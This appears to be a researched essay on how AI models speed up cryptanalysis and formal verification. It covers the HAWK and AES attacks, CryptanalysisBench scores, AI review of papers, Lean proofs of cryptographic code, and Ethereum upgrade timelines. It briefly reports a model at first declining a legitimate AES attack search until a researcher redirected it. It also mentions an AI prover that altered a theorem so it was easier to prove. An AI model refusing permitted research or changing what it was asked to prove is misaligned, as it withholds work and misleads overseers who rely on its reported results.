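A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the HAWK signature scheme, the secret key is a matrix (a table of numbers), B. The public key is the product Q = B\*B, where B\* is a mirrored form of B. An attacker who finds any permitted matrix with the same product can forge signatures.

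The best previously known attack searched for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of its hardest step. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes a new attack that uses a symmetry to lower that dimension. The entries of B are sums of powers of a number ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ turns B into a related matrix, τ(B). The attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), which relates the two matrices. An attacker who doesn't know B can't calculate V directly, but can use the public key to construct a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, in which V is one of the shortest vectors. Once the attacker has V, a further search gives a working key.

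For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the new attack reduces the dimension of the hardest step from 211 to 129. A standard rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 2^(0.292 × dimension), which gives about 2^62 for the old attack and 2^38 for the new one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives 2^64 for the old attack. By these estimates, the new attack needs between 17 million and 67 million times fewer operations.

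The larger versions remain impractical to break. The estimated work needed to break HAWK-512 falls from 2^150 logic gates to at most 2^108. This is still a meaningful break because HAWK-512 was supposed to offer 128 bits of security, as Aumasson (2026) points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*.

The researcher directing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several agents read the literature, ran experiments and sent each other messages. One of them rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

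The attack needed little new mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that a symmetry of this kind would lead to the key, but not that an attacker could find one in HAWK. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients. The model combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This kind of work suits a system trained on most of the field's literature that can sustain long, repetitive work.

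The attack on HAWK-256 was easy to check. The attack program takes a public key and returns a secret key within a few hours on one 96-core server. Straznickas and Weis ran it on two keys generated by HAWK's official software, which then accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. A mistaken attack would have failed this test. But HAWK-256 is a challenge version for attackers to practise on. The figures for the versions meant for real use depend on a proof and a cost model, which people still had to read.

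### The AES attack

AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers also attack versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. Mythos Preview improved an attack on the seven-round version. The attacker must first get someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the same unknown key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker builds a huge table of patterns that can occur partway through the cipher, then guesses parts of the key, works out which pattern each guess implies and looks it up in the table. In the previous best attack of this type, one of the guesses had 256 possible values, and each needed its own lookup. Mythos Preview found a method, which it named the Möbius Bridge, for computing a fingerprint of the pattern that is the same for all 256 values, so a single lookup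 is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further optimizations the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how one measures the running time.

At first the model declined to look for such an attack, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. An Anthropic researcher told it to look for something new and suggested seven rounds. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive prompts, all telling the model to stay on the target and aim higher. The model came up with the idea at the end of those three days and refined it over a few more.

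People then had to check the result. A computer can test individual steps of such an attack, but the claim is about the total work the attack requires, so someone has to confirm that no step is missing and that the total is right. Two Anthropic researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month before they were confident of this. They were not cryptographers, and part of that time went on learning the field. Specialists would probably have been faster, but there are few of them and they have other commitments.

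Anthropic has more confidence in a newer and less studied result, an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher, because the attack recovers keys in under an hour on a desktop computer.

Signature schemes and other public-key systems are probably more exposed to this kind of search than ciphers such as AES. They need a neat mathematical structure that makes a task easy for the holder of the secret key and hard for everyone else, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. The designers of a cipher such as AES can make it as messy as they like. Aumasson thinks the lack of a stronger attack on AES from Mythos Preview is perhaps more significant than the one it did find.

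### How checking changes the speedup

The AES attack took about one week to find and four to check, so checking took about 80% of the time. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to find the same attack without AI, so the table uses three guesses.

| Time people would need to find it | Speedup in finding | Speedup if both results need four weeks of checking | Speedup if only the AI's result does |
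|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 12 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 26 weeks | 26 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 52 weeks | 52 | 11.2 | 10.4 |

The last column takes into account that people who spend months developing an attack understand it by the end, though others would still want to review it.

If people would have needed a year to find the attack, AI made the research about 11 times faster, counting the time spent checking, rather than 52 times. A model that found the attack instantly would raise this only to 14, while halving the checking time for both results would raise it to 18. Checking is now the bottleneck for results like this one, and faster models will not remove it unless they also help with checking.

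The HAWK attack looks much better on this measure, since its 60 hours included verification. But Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, four to eight weeks later. Some of that time went to coordinating the announcement rather than checking the result.

Checking becomes a worse bottleneck as models produce more results. If a model found one AES-like attack a week, and each took two people a month to check, about eight people would be needed to check them full time. Anthropic writes that verification has already taken up "the vast majority" of its researchers' time on this work, and expects the same to happen in academic cryptography.

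Models also produce many results that look right but aren't. If only one in four were sound, and the false ones took as long to check, each sound result would take eight person-months of checking. Machine-checked proofs can replace much of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one that matters.

These calculations depend on guesses because Anthropic did not give the same problems to cryptographers working without AI. Saarinen offers an estimate for implementation, a more routine part of research. Saarinen and three PhD students used AI to implement three new cryptographic schemes in one to two weeks each, and Saarinen thinks the work would have taken five times as long without it. The estimate is one person's untested judgement, so it has the same weakness as the surveys of developers.

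Failed attempts are also hard to count. Anthropic says that each of its two successful searches cost about $100,000, but gives no total for searches that found nothing. If nine equally expensive searches failed for each one that worked, each result would cost $1 million. Other companies have also announced successes. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two improved attacks on an old form of RSA, and *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (TechNode, 2026) covers attacks on experimental schemes. These reports show that more than one company's models can find attacks, but they don't show how often the models fail.

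### AI as a reviewer

Models can also do some of the checking. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a paper that claimed to construct a SNARG, a short proof that a computation is correct, from a standard assumption about lattices. Cryptographers had long wanted such a construction and celebrated it. A few days later, Guan announced that the paper contained an error that neither author knew how to fix. According to *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026), Google's Gemini had found the error. The model was prompted to review the paper and then criticise its own review, and to repeat this once. Guan and Yogev dropped the main claim and kept the rest.

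Gemini also raised less relevant objections, and Google's account doesn't make clear whether any were wrong. The authors have to examine every objection, so a reviewer that raises fifty false alarms for each real error may take up more of their time than it saves.

HAWK provides a second case. On 25 June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, four researchers posted a different attack on it. They argued that the attack ran in polynomial time, which would have been far more damaging, but their argument relied on four untested assumptions. Saarinen spent 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If the claim was right, doubling the problem size should have multiplied the number of attempts needed by about eight. In the experiments, a quantity closely related to that number rose about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the error to the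 fourth assumption and published the refutation ten days after the original paper.

Cong Ling, one of the four, later wrote to NIST's mailing list that AI had outpaced the team twice, once in refuting their attack and once in finding a better one. Ling concluded that "humans are slower than AI". This is a striking concession from an expert, but Ling's team and Anthropic did not have the same resources.

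Lukasz Olejnik describes a still faster case in *AI grinding*. A journal received a paper in May on encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it, and published it in August. Olejnik began examining the paper that month, and a flaw turned up on the first day. The scheme adds random noise to hide its secret key, but a later step completely cancels some kinds of noise that the scheme's rules allow. Anyone can then usually calculate the secret key from the public key.

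Olejnik, who has a doctorate in computer science but not in cryptography or mathematics, argues that AI has made ideas for attacks easy to generate, so the hard part is now rejecting the bad ones. The method Olejnik developed with the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki is to let agents generate hypotheses aggressively and trust none of them. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that eight published constructions failed when tested this way, while three other targets yielded no attack. In one of the eight, a person who has committed to a secret message can later claim to have committed to any other, because the checking rule allows a multiplier of zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0.

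Errors like these are quick to confirm once somebody has pointed them out, but it is much harder to confirm that a scheme has none. So far, AI has more clearly shortened the time it takes to reject a bad scheme than the time it takes to accept a good one, and a protocol can't go into use until people accept it.

### CryptanalysisBench

Unlike anecdotes, a benchmark counts failures as well as successes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack, most of them from past NIST competitions. An agent receives a scheme's source code and has two hours to write a program that breaks it, for example by recovering a hidden key. A computer then runs the program against new keys, so nobody has to judge the answer.

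Cryptographers had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. They had found none on nearly all the other 142, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions of these. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two attempts in July 2026. Newer models may do better.

| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easiest | Weakened, hardest | Full strength, no known practical attack |
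|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The first column partly measures memory, because most of those attacks had already been published when the models were trained. One exception is an efficient attack on AIMer, a signature scheme. Researchers published it in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models broke AIMer in an easier setting with simpler methods, but none rediscovered that attack.

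Most of the successes in the last column came from faults in sample code or specifications, not the new discoveries that the column seems to measure. Between them, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in their sample code, two had gaps in their specifications, and only two had flawed designs. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, so two queries are enough to reveal the key. KINDI's designers had published an incorrect proof that they could safely leave out a standard safeguard. The computer could confirm that all 14 attacks worked, but it took further analysis to find out which of them exposed flaws in the design.

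Fluri and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. It then solved 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. Among the other tasks, it solved 57 that it had failed before. In about 49 of those 57, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run, and it used the extra time mostly to turn the idea into a working attack. The scores can't include an attack that needs as much computation as the one on AES, because no computer could run it.

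### What early attacks do to schedules

NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its signature competition on 14 May 2026, citing its strong performance. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates. Anthropic's attack reached NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it independently within about five hours, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme roughly 17 hours after the announcement. The team had known about the attack since June. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn, which leaves eight candidates.

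The designers could have restored the lost security by roughly doubling the key size. But people wanted HAWK because it was fast and its signatures took only 555 bytes, so a repaired version would have had few advantages.

Finding the flaw at this stage may have saved many years. If NIST had standardised HAWK first, organisations would have begun installing it and then had to replace it, and a large organisation can take a decade or more to change its cryptography. Many organisations have not yet moved to post-quantum algorithms, so this is a good time for better attacks to appear.

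HAWK's designers lost a scheme they had first published in December 2022. The competition can continue with its eight other candidates, so its end date may not change. But anyone who wants to replace HAWK with a new lattice-based scheme has to design one, and the first two rounds of review took about 34 months, from July 2023 to May 2026.

Suppose AI cuts such a review from 34 months to six, and that designers need a year to replace a broken scheme. If the first design survives, the project saves 28 months. If AI finds a flaw that people would have missed, the project needs a review, a redesign and another review, which take 24 months and still save ten. If the second design also fails, another redesign and review bring the total to 42 months, eight more than without AI, but only because reviewers without AI would have approved a broken scheme after 34 months.

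An attack can add work even if it breaks nothing. In November 2026 Anthropic shared further results with outside cryptographers, including a quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of the post-quantum standards that organisations are now installing. Unreleased Claude models found the attack, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers that reviews such incidents, explains that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. But the computation it needs grows much more slowly as keys get larger, so larger keys add less protection than people had believed.

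CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave organisations with older systems that are easier for a quantum computer to break. It also urges NIST to prioritise additional standards with different designs, each of which would need its own review. The group published this assessment two weeks after Anthropic shared the results. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't yet know whether the improvements will make the current standards easier to break.

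## Can machines check cryptographic code?

If machines could check cryptographic code as well as expert reviewers, AI could speed up both coding and audits, and p, the share of the schedule that AI can speed up, would be much larger. Engineers now use two kinds of automatic check. Formal verification can show that the code has a stated property for every possible input. In an AI audit, a model looks for flaws in the code, including ones that nobody thought to rule out, but it may miss some.

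Some developers already rely heavily on proofs. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, the Ethereum developer Yoichi Hirai describes using a phone to merge pull requests that come with new Lean proofs. Hirai writes that the code is usually correct if the automated checks pass. But other specialists have found serious flaws in libraries whose makers had formally verified much of the code.

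### From production code to a theorem

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* how their company, Runtime Verification, proves properties of cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. The Ethereum Foundation paid for the work. Much of the code came from Plonky3, a toolkit used in several *zero-knowledge virtual machines*, which run a program and produce a short proof that they ran it correctly. A bug in Plonky3 could make such proofs worthless.

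One Plonky3 function decides how many times to halve a table of data in one round of a protocol. Suppose the table has 2^10 entries and must end with 2^3, more data will join when it reaches 2^8, and a round may halve it at most four times. These conditions set limits of 7, 2 and 4 halvings, so the function returns the smallest, 2. Proving a property of this function takes four steps.

1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean. Two programs called Charon and Aeneas do this together, and a third, Hax, is an alternative. The Lean version makes possible failures explicit. These numbers can't be negative, for example, so each subtraction returns either a result or an error.
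2. An engineer writes the specification by hand or takes it from a library of formalised cryptography. For this function, one requirement is that the result never exceeds the maximum for a round. Another is that it never takes the table below its final size.
3. Engineers prove that the translated code meets the specification. They write some proofs themselves, leave routine algebra to Lean's built-in automation, and give other parts to AI provers, systems that search for proofs. Klaus and colleagues used two, Aristotle and Aleph.
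4. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, checks every step. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a mistake by an AI prover wastes time but doesn't make a false theorem pass.

Aleph proved both requirements. The first is simple, because the function ends by returning the smaller of two numbers, one of which is the maximum. Aleph proved a general lemma about such choices and another showing which steps must have led to a successful result, then combined the two.

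A harder proof concerned the halving itself, which the protocol calls folding. Any polynomial f can be split into even and odd powers, f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²). Folding replaces f with e + βo, which is half the size, where β is a random number. The code never sees e or o. It receives f(x) and f(−x) and computes

(f(x) + f(−x) + β(f(x) − f(−x))/x) / 2

The sum f(x) + f(−x) equals 2e(x²), and the difference divided by x equals 2o(x²), so the result is e(x²) + βo(x²), as required. The code does this arithmetic modulo a prime p. The engineers proved that the code matches the mathematical definition, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows if p² fits into 64 bits and every input is below p. Proving that the code matches the definition needed human direction.

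The company worked on eight targets, but Klaus and colleagues credit an AI prover with only two theorems, both proved by Aleph. These were among six theorems they had stated about the round function in its Hax version, and the other four were still unproved when they wrote. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists all six as proved in a separate version made with Aeneas. People also had to find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and decide what to assume about code outside the proof.

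A correct proof can cover less than its description suggests. Klaus and colleagues describe Aleph's second theorem as a limit on the function's result, but the printed theorem applies only when no more data is due to be added to the table. The limit also holds when more data is due, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

The translators don't support all of Rust either. Plonky3's real folding function uses features that Aeneas can't translate, so the engineers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler function and proved that one correct. They consider the two equivalent, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that equivalence. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports gaps in Hax as well, and Klaus and colleagues used Hax only for the kinds of code they considered safe.

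A typical first project takes two of the company's engineers four to eight weeks and covers a single function or a small module. At that rate, proving a whole protocol correct would take a long time, so how much proofs help a schedule depends on how quickly AI can reduce the work.

### How much time AI saves

One of the best-documented examples comes from Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Move's *borrow checker* rejects programs that might misuse a reference to data, for example by following it after the data has moved. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker and a machine-checked proof that it works. One researcher, Ilya Sergey, used Claude Code to write the 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. About 23,000 lines are the main proofs, and the rest includes definitions, tools and tests.

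Nobody did the same work without AI, so the time saved depends on a guess about how long that would have taken. A presentation on the Lean website (2026) estimates five to six months, whereas Nowacki and colleagues write that such a project would traditionally take a person-year. At 21 working days a month, the task speedup is 4 to 5 under the first estimate and about 9 under the second. Nowacki and colleagues also conjecture that AI cuts the cost "by an order of magnitude or more", which is more than either estimate implies.

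Claude was best at repairing proofs after a change. Adding one feature to the language affected more than 30 files but took only a day, because the same small change worked almost everywhere. Fast repair could matter more for a schedule than the speed of the first proof, since engineers used to repair proofs by hand whenever the code changed. Claude was worse at coming up with new ideas. Twice it worked on an approach that could not succeed, until Sergey found a different one.

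Succinct, a company that makes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, tried the same approach on its own research. Its protocol VEIL relied on 30 pages of argument that nobody outside the company had reviewed. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Dalal, reports that formalising the main theorems took one to two times as much human time as writing the paper. Dalal says that experts often need ten times as much time as the paper took to write. That would make the speedup 5 to 10 times, but the expert baseline is a rule of thumb.

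If the paper took a month to write, writing and formalising it would take eleven months by hand and two or three with AI. But most cryptographers wouldn't have formalised it at all, and compared with only writing the paper, the AI-assisted proof doubled or tripled the work. Formalising it helped Succinct find a real error. One protocol gave a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the paper claimed, though this made no difference in practice. Dalal doesn't think the proof replaces peer review, so in this case AI made it practical to add a check on top of the existing one.

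The company Axiom has gone further by checking production code. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes proofs for two widely used hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. In a zero-knowledge system, a *circuit* is a set of equations that the record of a correct computation must satisfy. If an equation is missing, somebody may be able to prove that a wrong fingerprint is right. Axiom extracted the equations from its production code, based the specifications on NIST's standards, and had AI agents prove that any record satisfying the equations contains the right fingerprint. This shows that agents can do such work, but Sun gives no figures for time or cost, so we can't tell how much faster they are.

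Other reported results vary widely. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes four attempts with Claude that failed on one difficult case, after which a student finished all the remaining cases in two days.

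Mathematics offers much larger examples. Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, people had expected this to take years. Axiom Math, a different company from Axiom, reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff and dozens of agents took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also exposed a problem in a published argument.

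For the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is part of that classification, AI can be compared with the time people actually took. Han (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that 15 people once took six years to formalise the theorem, while a Chinese team's AI workflow formalised it and three others in seven months. In early September, one member of the team still thought that a complete check of the classification was a very long way off, but Axiom Math published one less than eight weeks later.

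| Work | Time with AI | Time without AI | Implied speedup | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | 5–6 months, or a person-year | 4–5, or about 9 | Guesses, one by the authors |
| VEIL | 1–2 times as long as writing the paper | 10 times as long | 5–10 | The author's rule of thumb |
| Compiler proof | 96 hours | Several months | 5 to over 20 | The author's earlier, similar proof |
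| Feit–Thompson theorem | 7 months, with three more theorems | 6 years | At least 10 | A real project with older tools |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Years | Over 60 | An expectation |

The range for the compiler proof assumes that "several months" means three. The speedup is about 5 if the 96 hours were working time and over 20 if they were four full days. None of the speedups in the table accounts for the cost of the models.

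Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also easy to check. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled Anthropic's code and ran the standard checking tool. Nobody had to read the proof's 13 million lines of Lean, whereas people spent several hundred hours confirming Claude's attack on AES.

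But Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. Dalal writes that a reviewer of a complete cryptographic protocol may have to read a thousand lines of Lean just to know what the theorem means. People at Succinct spent most of their time on those lines, and Claude made errors in them that were easy to miss. It sometimes confused "for every attacker there is a simulation" with "one simulation works for every attacker", and it modelled attackers who forgot information that real ones would keep. Dalal recommends writing these lines by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

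### Buterin's case for proofs and its limits

Buterin argued in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (May 2026) that proofs can restore the accuracy that software loses when AI writes most of it. They help most where the goal is much simpler than the program. The software behind STARKs, for example, is very complicated, but its main guarantee is short. If a STARK proof that a program gives a certain output passes verification, then either the program does give that output or somebody has broken the hash function.

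Buterin also expects proofs to make code faster. AI could write one version of a program in assembly language, which runs quickly but is hard for people to read, and another version that is only meant to be easy to read. A proof would show that the two always behave the same way, so reviewers would only need to read the second. The main example is evm-asm, an attempt to do this for the virtual machine that runs Ethereum's programs. It is far from finished, and Reservoir's *evm.asm* describes it as prototype quality and not for production use.

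Buterin accepts that no proof can show that code does exactly what people want. Tests, type systems and proofs let developers express their intentions in several ways and check that the versions agree, but the check still passes if every version contains the same mistake.

A very small Lean program shows how this can happen:

```
def encrypt (key message : Nat) : Nat := message
def decrypt (key ciphertext : Nat) : Nat := ciphertext

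theorem round_trip (key message : Nat) :
    decrypt key (encrypt key message) = message := rfl
```

The theorem is that decrypting an encrypted message always gives back the original. Lean accepts the proof, but the program returns the message unchanged instead of encrypting it, so anyone can read it. The developer forgot to require that only the recipient can read the message.

Real omissions are harder to see. Buterin recalls a 1979 encryption scheme whose designer, Michael Rabin, proved on paper that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor the key, a problem believed to be hard. The proof was right and made the scheme seem very secure, but it didn't consider attackers who trick the owner into decrypting a few chosen messages and use the answers to factor the key.

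A theorem can also be true and useful but cover only a narrow property. In August 2026 Runtime Verification announced a proof that an Android component that reads data from apps never panics (stops abruptly), whatever the input. This rules out one kind of attack, but the component could still misread its input.

Formal verification is also limited because engineers rarely prove everything. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that stopped some of Signal's messages from being decrypted. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant and a false proof about how to store data.

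Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, had already described its proofs as partial. In February, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in Cryspen's verified code. Kobeissi's later list may contradict this, depending partly on whether a specification counts as verified code. Bhargavan also describes HACL\*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of generated code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to different platforms.

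This record is good evidence that proofs help and that they have limits. The verified algorithms caused few problems, and reviewers could concentrate on the small remainder, which still needed review.

A program that gives the right answer can still leak a secret through a side channel, such as its running time or power use. Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte code with one that a visitor sends, and stops at the first wrong byte. An engineer can prove that the server accepts only the right code, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct bytes at the start. An attacker who can measure this difference reliably can find the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128.

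Programmers can write comparisons that always take the same time, but Bhargavan warns that a compiler may turn them back into comparisons whose timing varies. Libcrux doesn't come with a proof that this won't happen. Engineers can prove resistance to some physical attacks, but only for a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure. Buterin notes that real chips can leak information that such models omit, for example when a signal depends on both the old and the new value in a circuit.

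Compilers and processors can also differ from the models used in proofs. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the proof's model of the processor had no such limit.

Even the checking software can have bugs. Programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean so that they can compare the results. AI provers may also change a theorem to make it easier to prove, and Buterin reports that one model did this. Axiom guards against this with a program that compares the theorem an agent proved with the one it was asked to prove.

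Tests that take little effort can catch some bad specifications. Feng and Sergey (2026) ran randomly generated tests on specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code and found that about 10% were too weak. For the Move proof, Sergey compared the formal borrow checker with the real one on 156 programs. Sergey also checked 31 programs against the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem wouldn't apply to real programs if its assumptions were never true.

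Given these limits, Buterin proposes keeping the most sensitive software small, putting most of the verification effort there, and running everything else with as few permissions as possible. This would also save time, because engineers would have much less code to specify and prove.

### What AI audits find and miss

AI audits don't need a specification, so teams can start using them much sooner. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that the firm's AI tools found real vulnerabilities in several cryptographic projects, including Cloudflare's library CIRCL and OpenVM, the system whose hash circuits Axiom verified. Auditing these projects by hand would have taken a long time. The report calls for caution because zkSecurity sells such a tool, but the firm admits that its AI missed bugs its staff found later.

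Human audits miss bugs too. In June 2026 the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed that a circuit lacked an equation needed to stop people from spending the same money twice. The flaw could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. According to Sun, it had survived four years of testing and audits before a researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

AI can also check things that human audits normally leave out. In the first two known attacks on live zero-knowledge circuits, the developers had not correctly completed the setup that generates a circuit's keys. zkSecurity notes that audits usually exclude this step, but that a very simple prompt is enough to detect the mistake.

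Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to prove the code correct, probably because a proof can't be completed past a faulty line that a reviewer might skim over. Failed proofs also exposed three errors in the Move project's rules, one of them in the design itself.

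Finding more bugs creates more *triage*, the work of deciding which reports are real and which matter. Programs that pay people for reporting bugs now receive many duplicates and worthless AI-written reports alongside valuable ones. Suppose an AI audit produces 60 reports, six of them real, and an engineer needs three hours to check each. Triage takes 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. A tool that found the same six bugs with six false alarms would cut this to 36 hours.

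AI can help remove duplicate findings and test whether an attack works, but zkSecurity warns that even an AI-written demonstration of a bug can be worthless. It expects validation to become the bottleneck. It also considers most three-year-old audits almost worthless, even if the code hasn't changed, because attackers now have better tools. If so, a long project may need several audits instead of one.

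### What people still have to check

Proofs remove the need for people to follow every step of an argument. The author of *Asking the Right Question* (2026) writes that a person still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much smaller than the proof. For cryptographic code, people currently have to check at least the following:

- whether the theorem covers what users need and what real attackers can do
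- whether its assumptions hold where the software will run
- whether the code in the proof is the code that users install, including any part that engineers rewrote to make it translatable
- whether the parts without proofs are safe, and whether the finished product leaks secrets through timing or power use
- whether the flaws that AI tools report are real, and which ones to fix first

Models can assist with all of these, but somebody has to decide what the system is supposed to protect. zkSecurity expects reviewing the proofs themselves to become a separate kind of security work, so verification also adds a stage to the process.

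Suppose a human audit takes twelve weeks, eight of them spent reading the implementation line by line and four on everything else. If proofs cut the eight weeks to two, the audit takes six. But if reviewing a new specification adds three weeks, the audit takes nine, which is only 1.33 times faster than before.

The next version could benefit more. If the specification stays the same and AI repairs the proofs, the audit takes six weeks, half as long as before. Microsoft's developers already work in a similar way on SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, adapting the proofs as they optimise the code for different processors. One of them, Son Ho, says in the Lean presentation, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

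## Ethereum's upgrade schedule since the 2026 prediction

About nine months have passed since Vitalik Buterin suggested that Ethereum might finish its roadmap much faster than people expect. Ethereum's developers publish their plans and test dates, so anyone can compare the schedule of February 2026 with what has happened since. Ethereum is a demanding test of whether faster coding shortens schedules, because all its operators must switch to new rules at the same moment. A client that switches late or applies a rule differently falls out of consensus with the rest of the network.

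### How an upgrade reaches the network

Client developers begin an upgrade by discussing Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs) on regular calls and moving the ones they want from "proposed" to "considered" to "scheduled". Each client team then adds the scheduled changes to its own program. Operators run two clients side by side, one to execute transactions and one to reach consensus with other computers on blocks. Several teams write competing versions of each.

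The teams first test their clients together on *devnets*, short-lived test networks. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. Once a devnet with every planned feature is stable, the teams release new clients, carry out final security reviews and upgrade the public test networks, currently Sepolia and Hoodi. They announce a date for mainnet only after these steps. A change may also go back to research if problems appear on a devnet.

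Coding agents can draft a specification, write the change for each client, generate tests, look for inputs that two clients handle differently, and search existing applications for code that the new rules would break. They help less with choosing what goes into an upgrade, because the client teams have to agree on it. They also do less to shorten the time that developers set aside for other people to test and install the upgrade.

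Operators had one month to switch clients before the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, according to Blockworks' *Fusaka upgrade on track as devs eye December mainnet fork*. The plan for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes 30-day windows for audits and bug hunts before and after each test fork, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Sets Sights on Glamsterdam Post-Fusaka Rollout*.

Fusaka reached its first public test network on 1 October 2025 and mainnet on 3 December, 63 days later, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) considered Fusaka's test-network forks much smoother than usual. If upgrades came every six months, 63 days would be about a third of each interval. Even if everything else took no time, upgrades could come at most 2.9 times as often, unless developers shortened public testing or ran it alongside work on the next upgrade.

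### What developers planned and what happened

On 18 February 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* targeted the first half of 2026 for Glamsterdam and later in the year for Hegotá, the upgrade after it.

| Date | Glamsterdam | Hegotá | Longer roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Mainnet in the first half of 2026 | Mainnet later in 2026 | Seven forks by 2029 |
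| July 2026 | Still on devnets | Expected to be the last fork before the rebuild | Six forks by 2029, with a rebuild lasting three to four years |
| September 2026 | Mainnet assumed for December 2026 | Client teams to start implementation in late 2026 | Full quantum resistance by December 2029 |
| December 2026 | Running on Sepolia, with Hoodi due on 15 December | Work continuing alongside Glamsterdam | December 2029 target due for reassessment in January 2027 |

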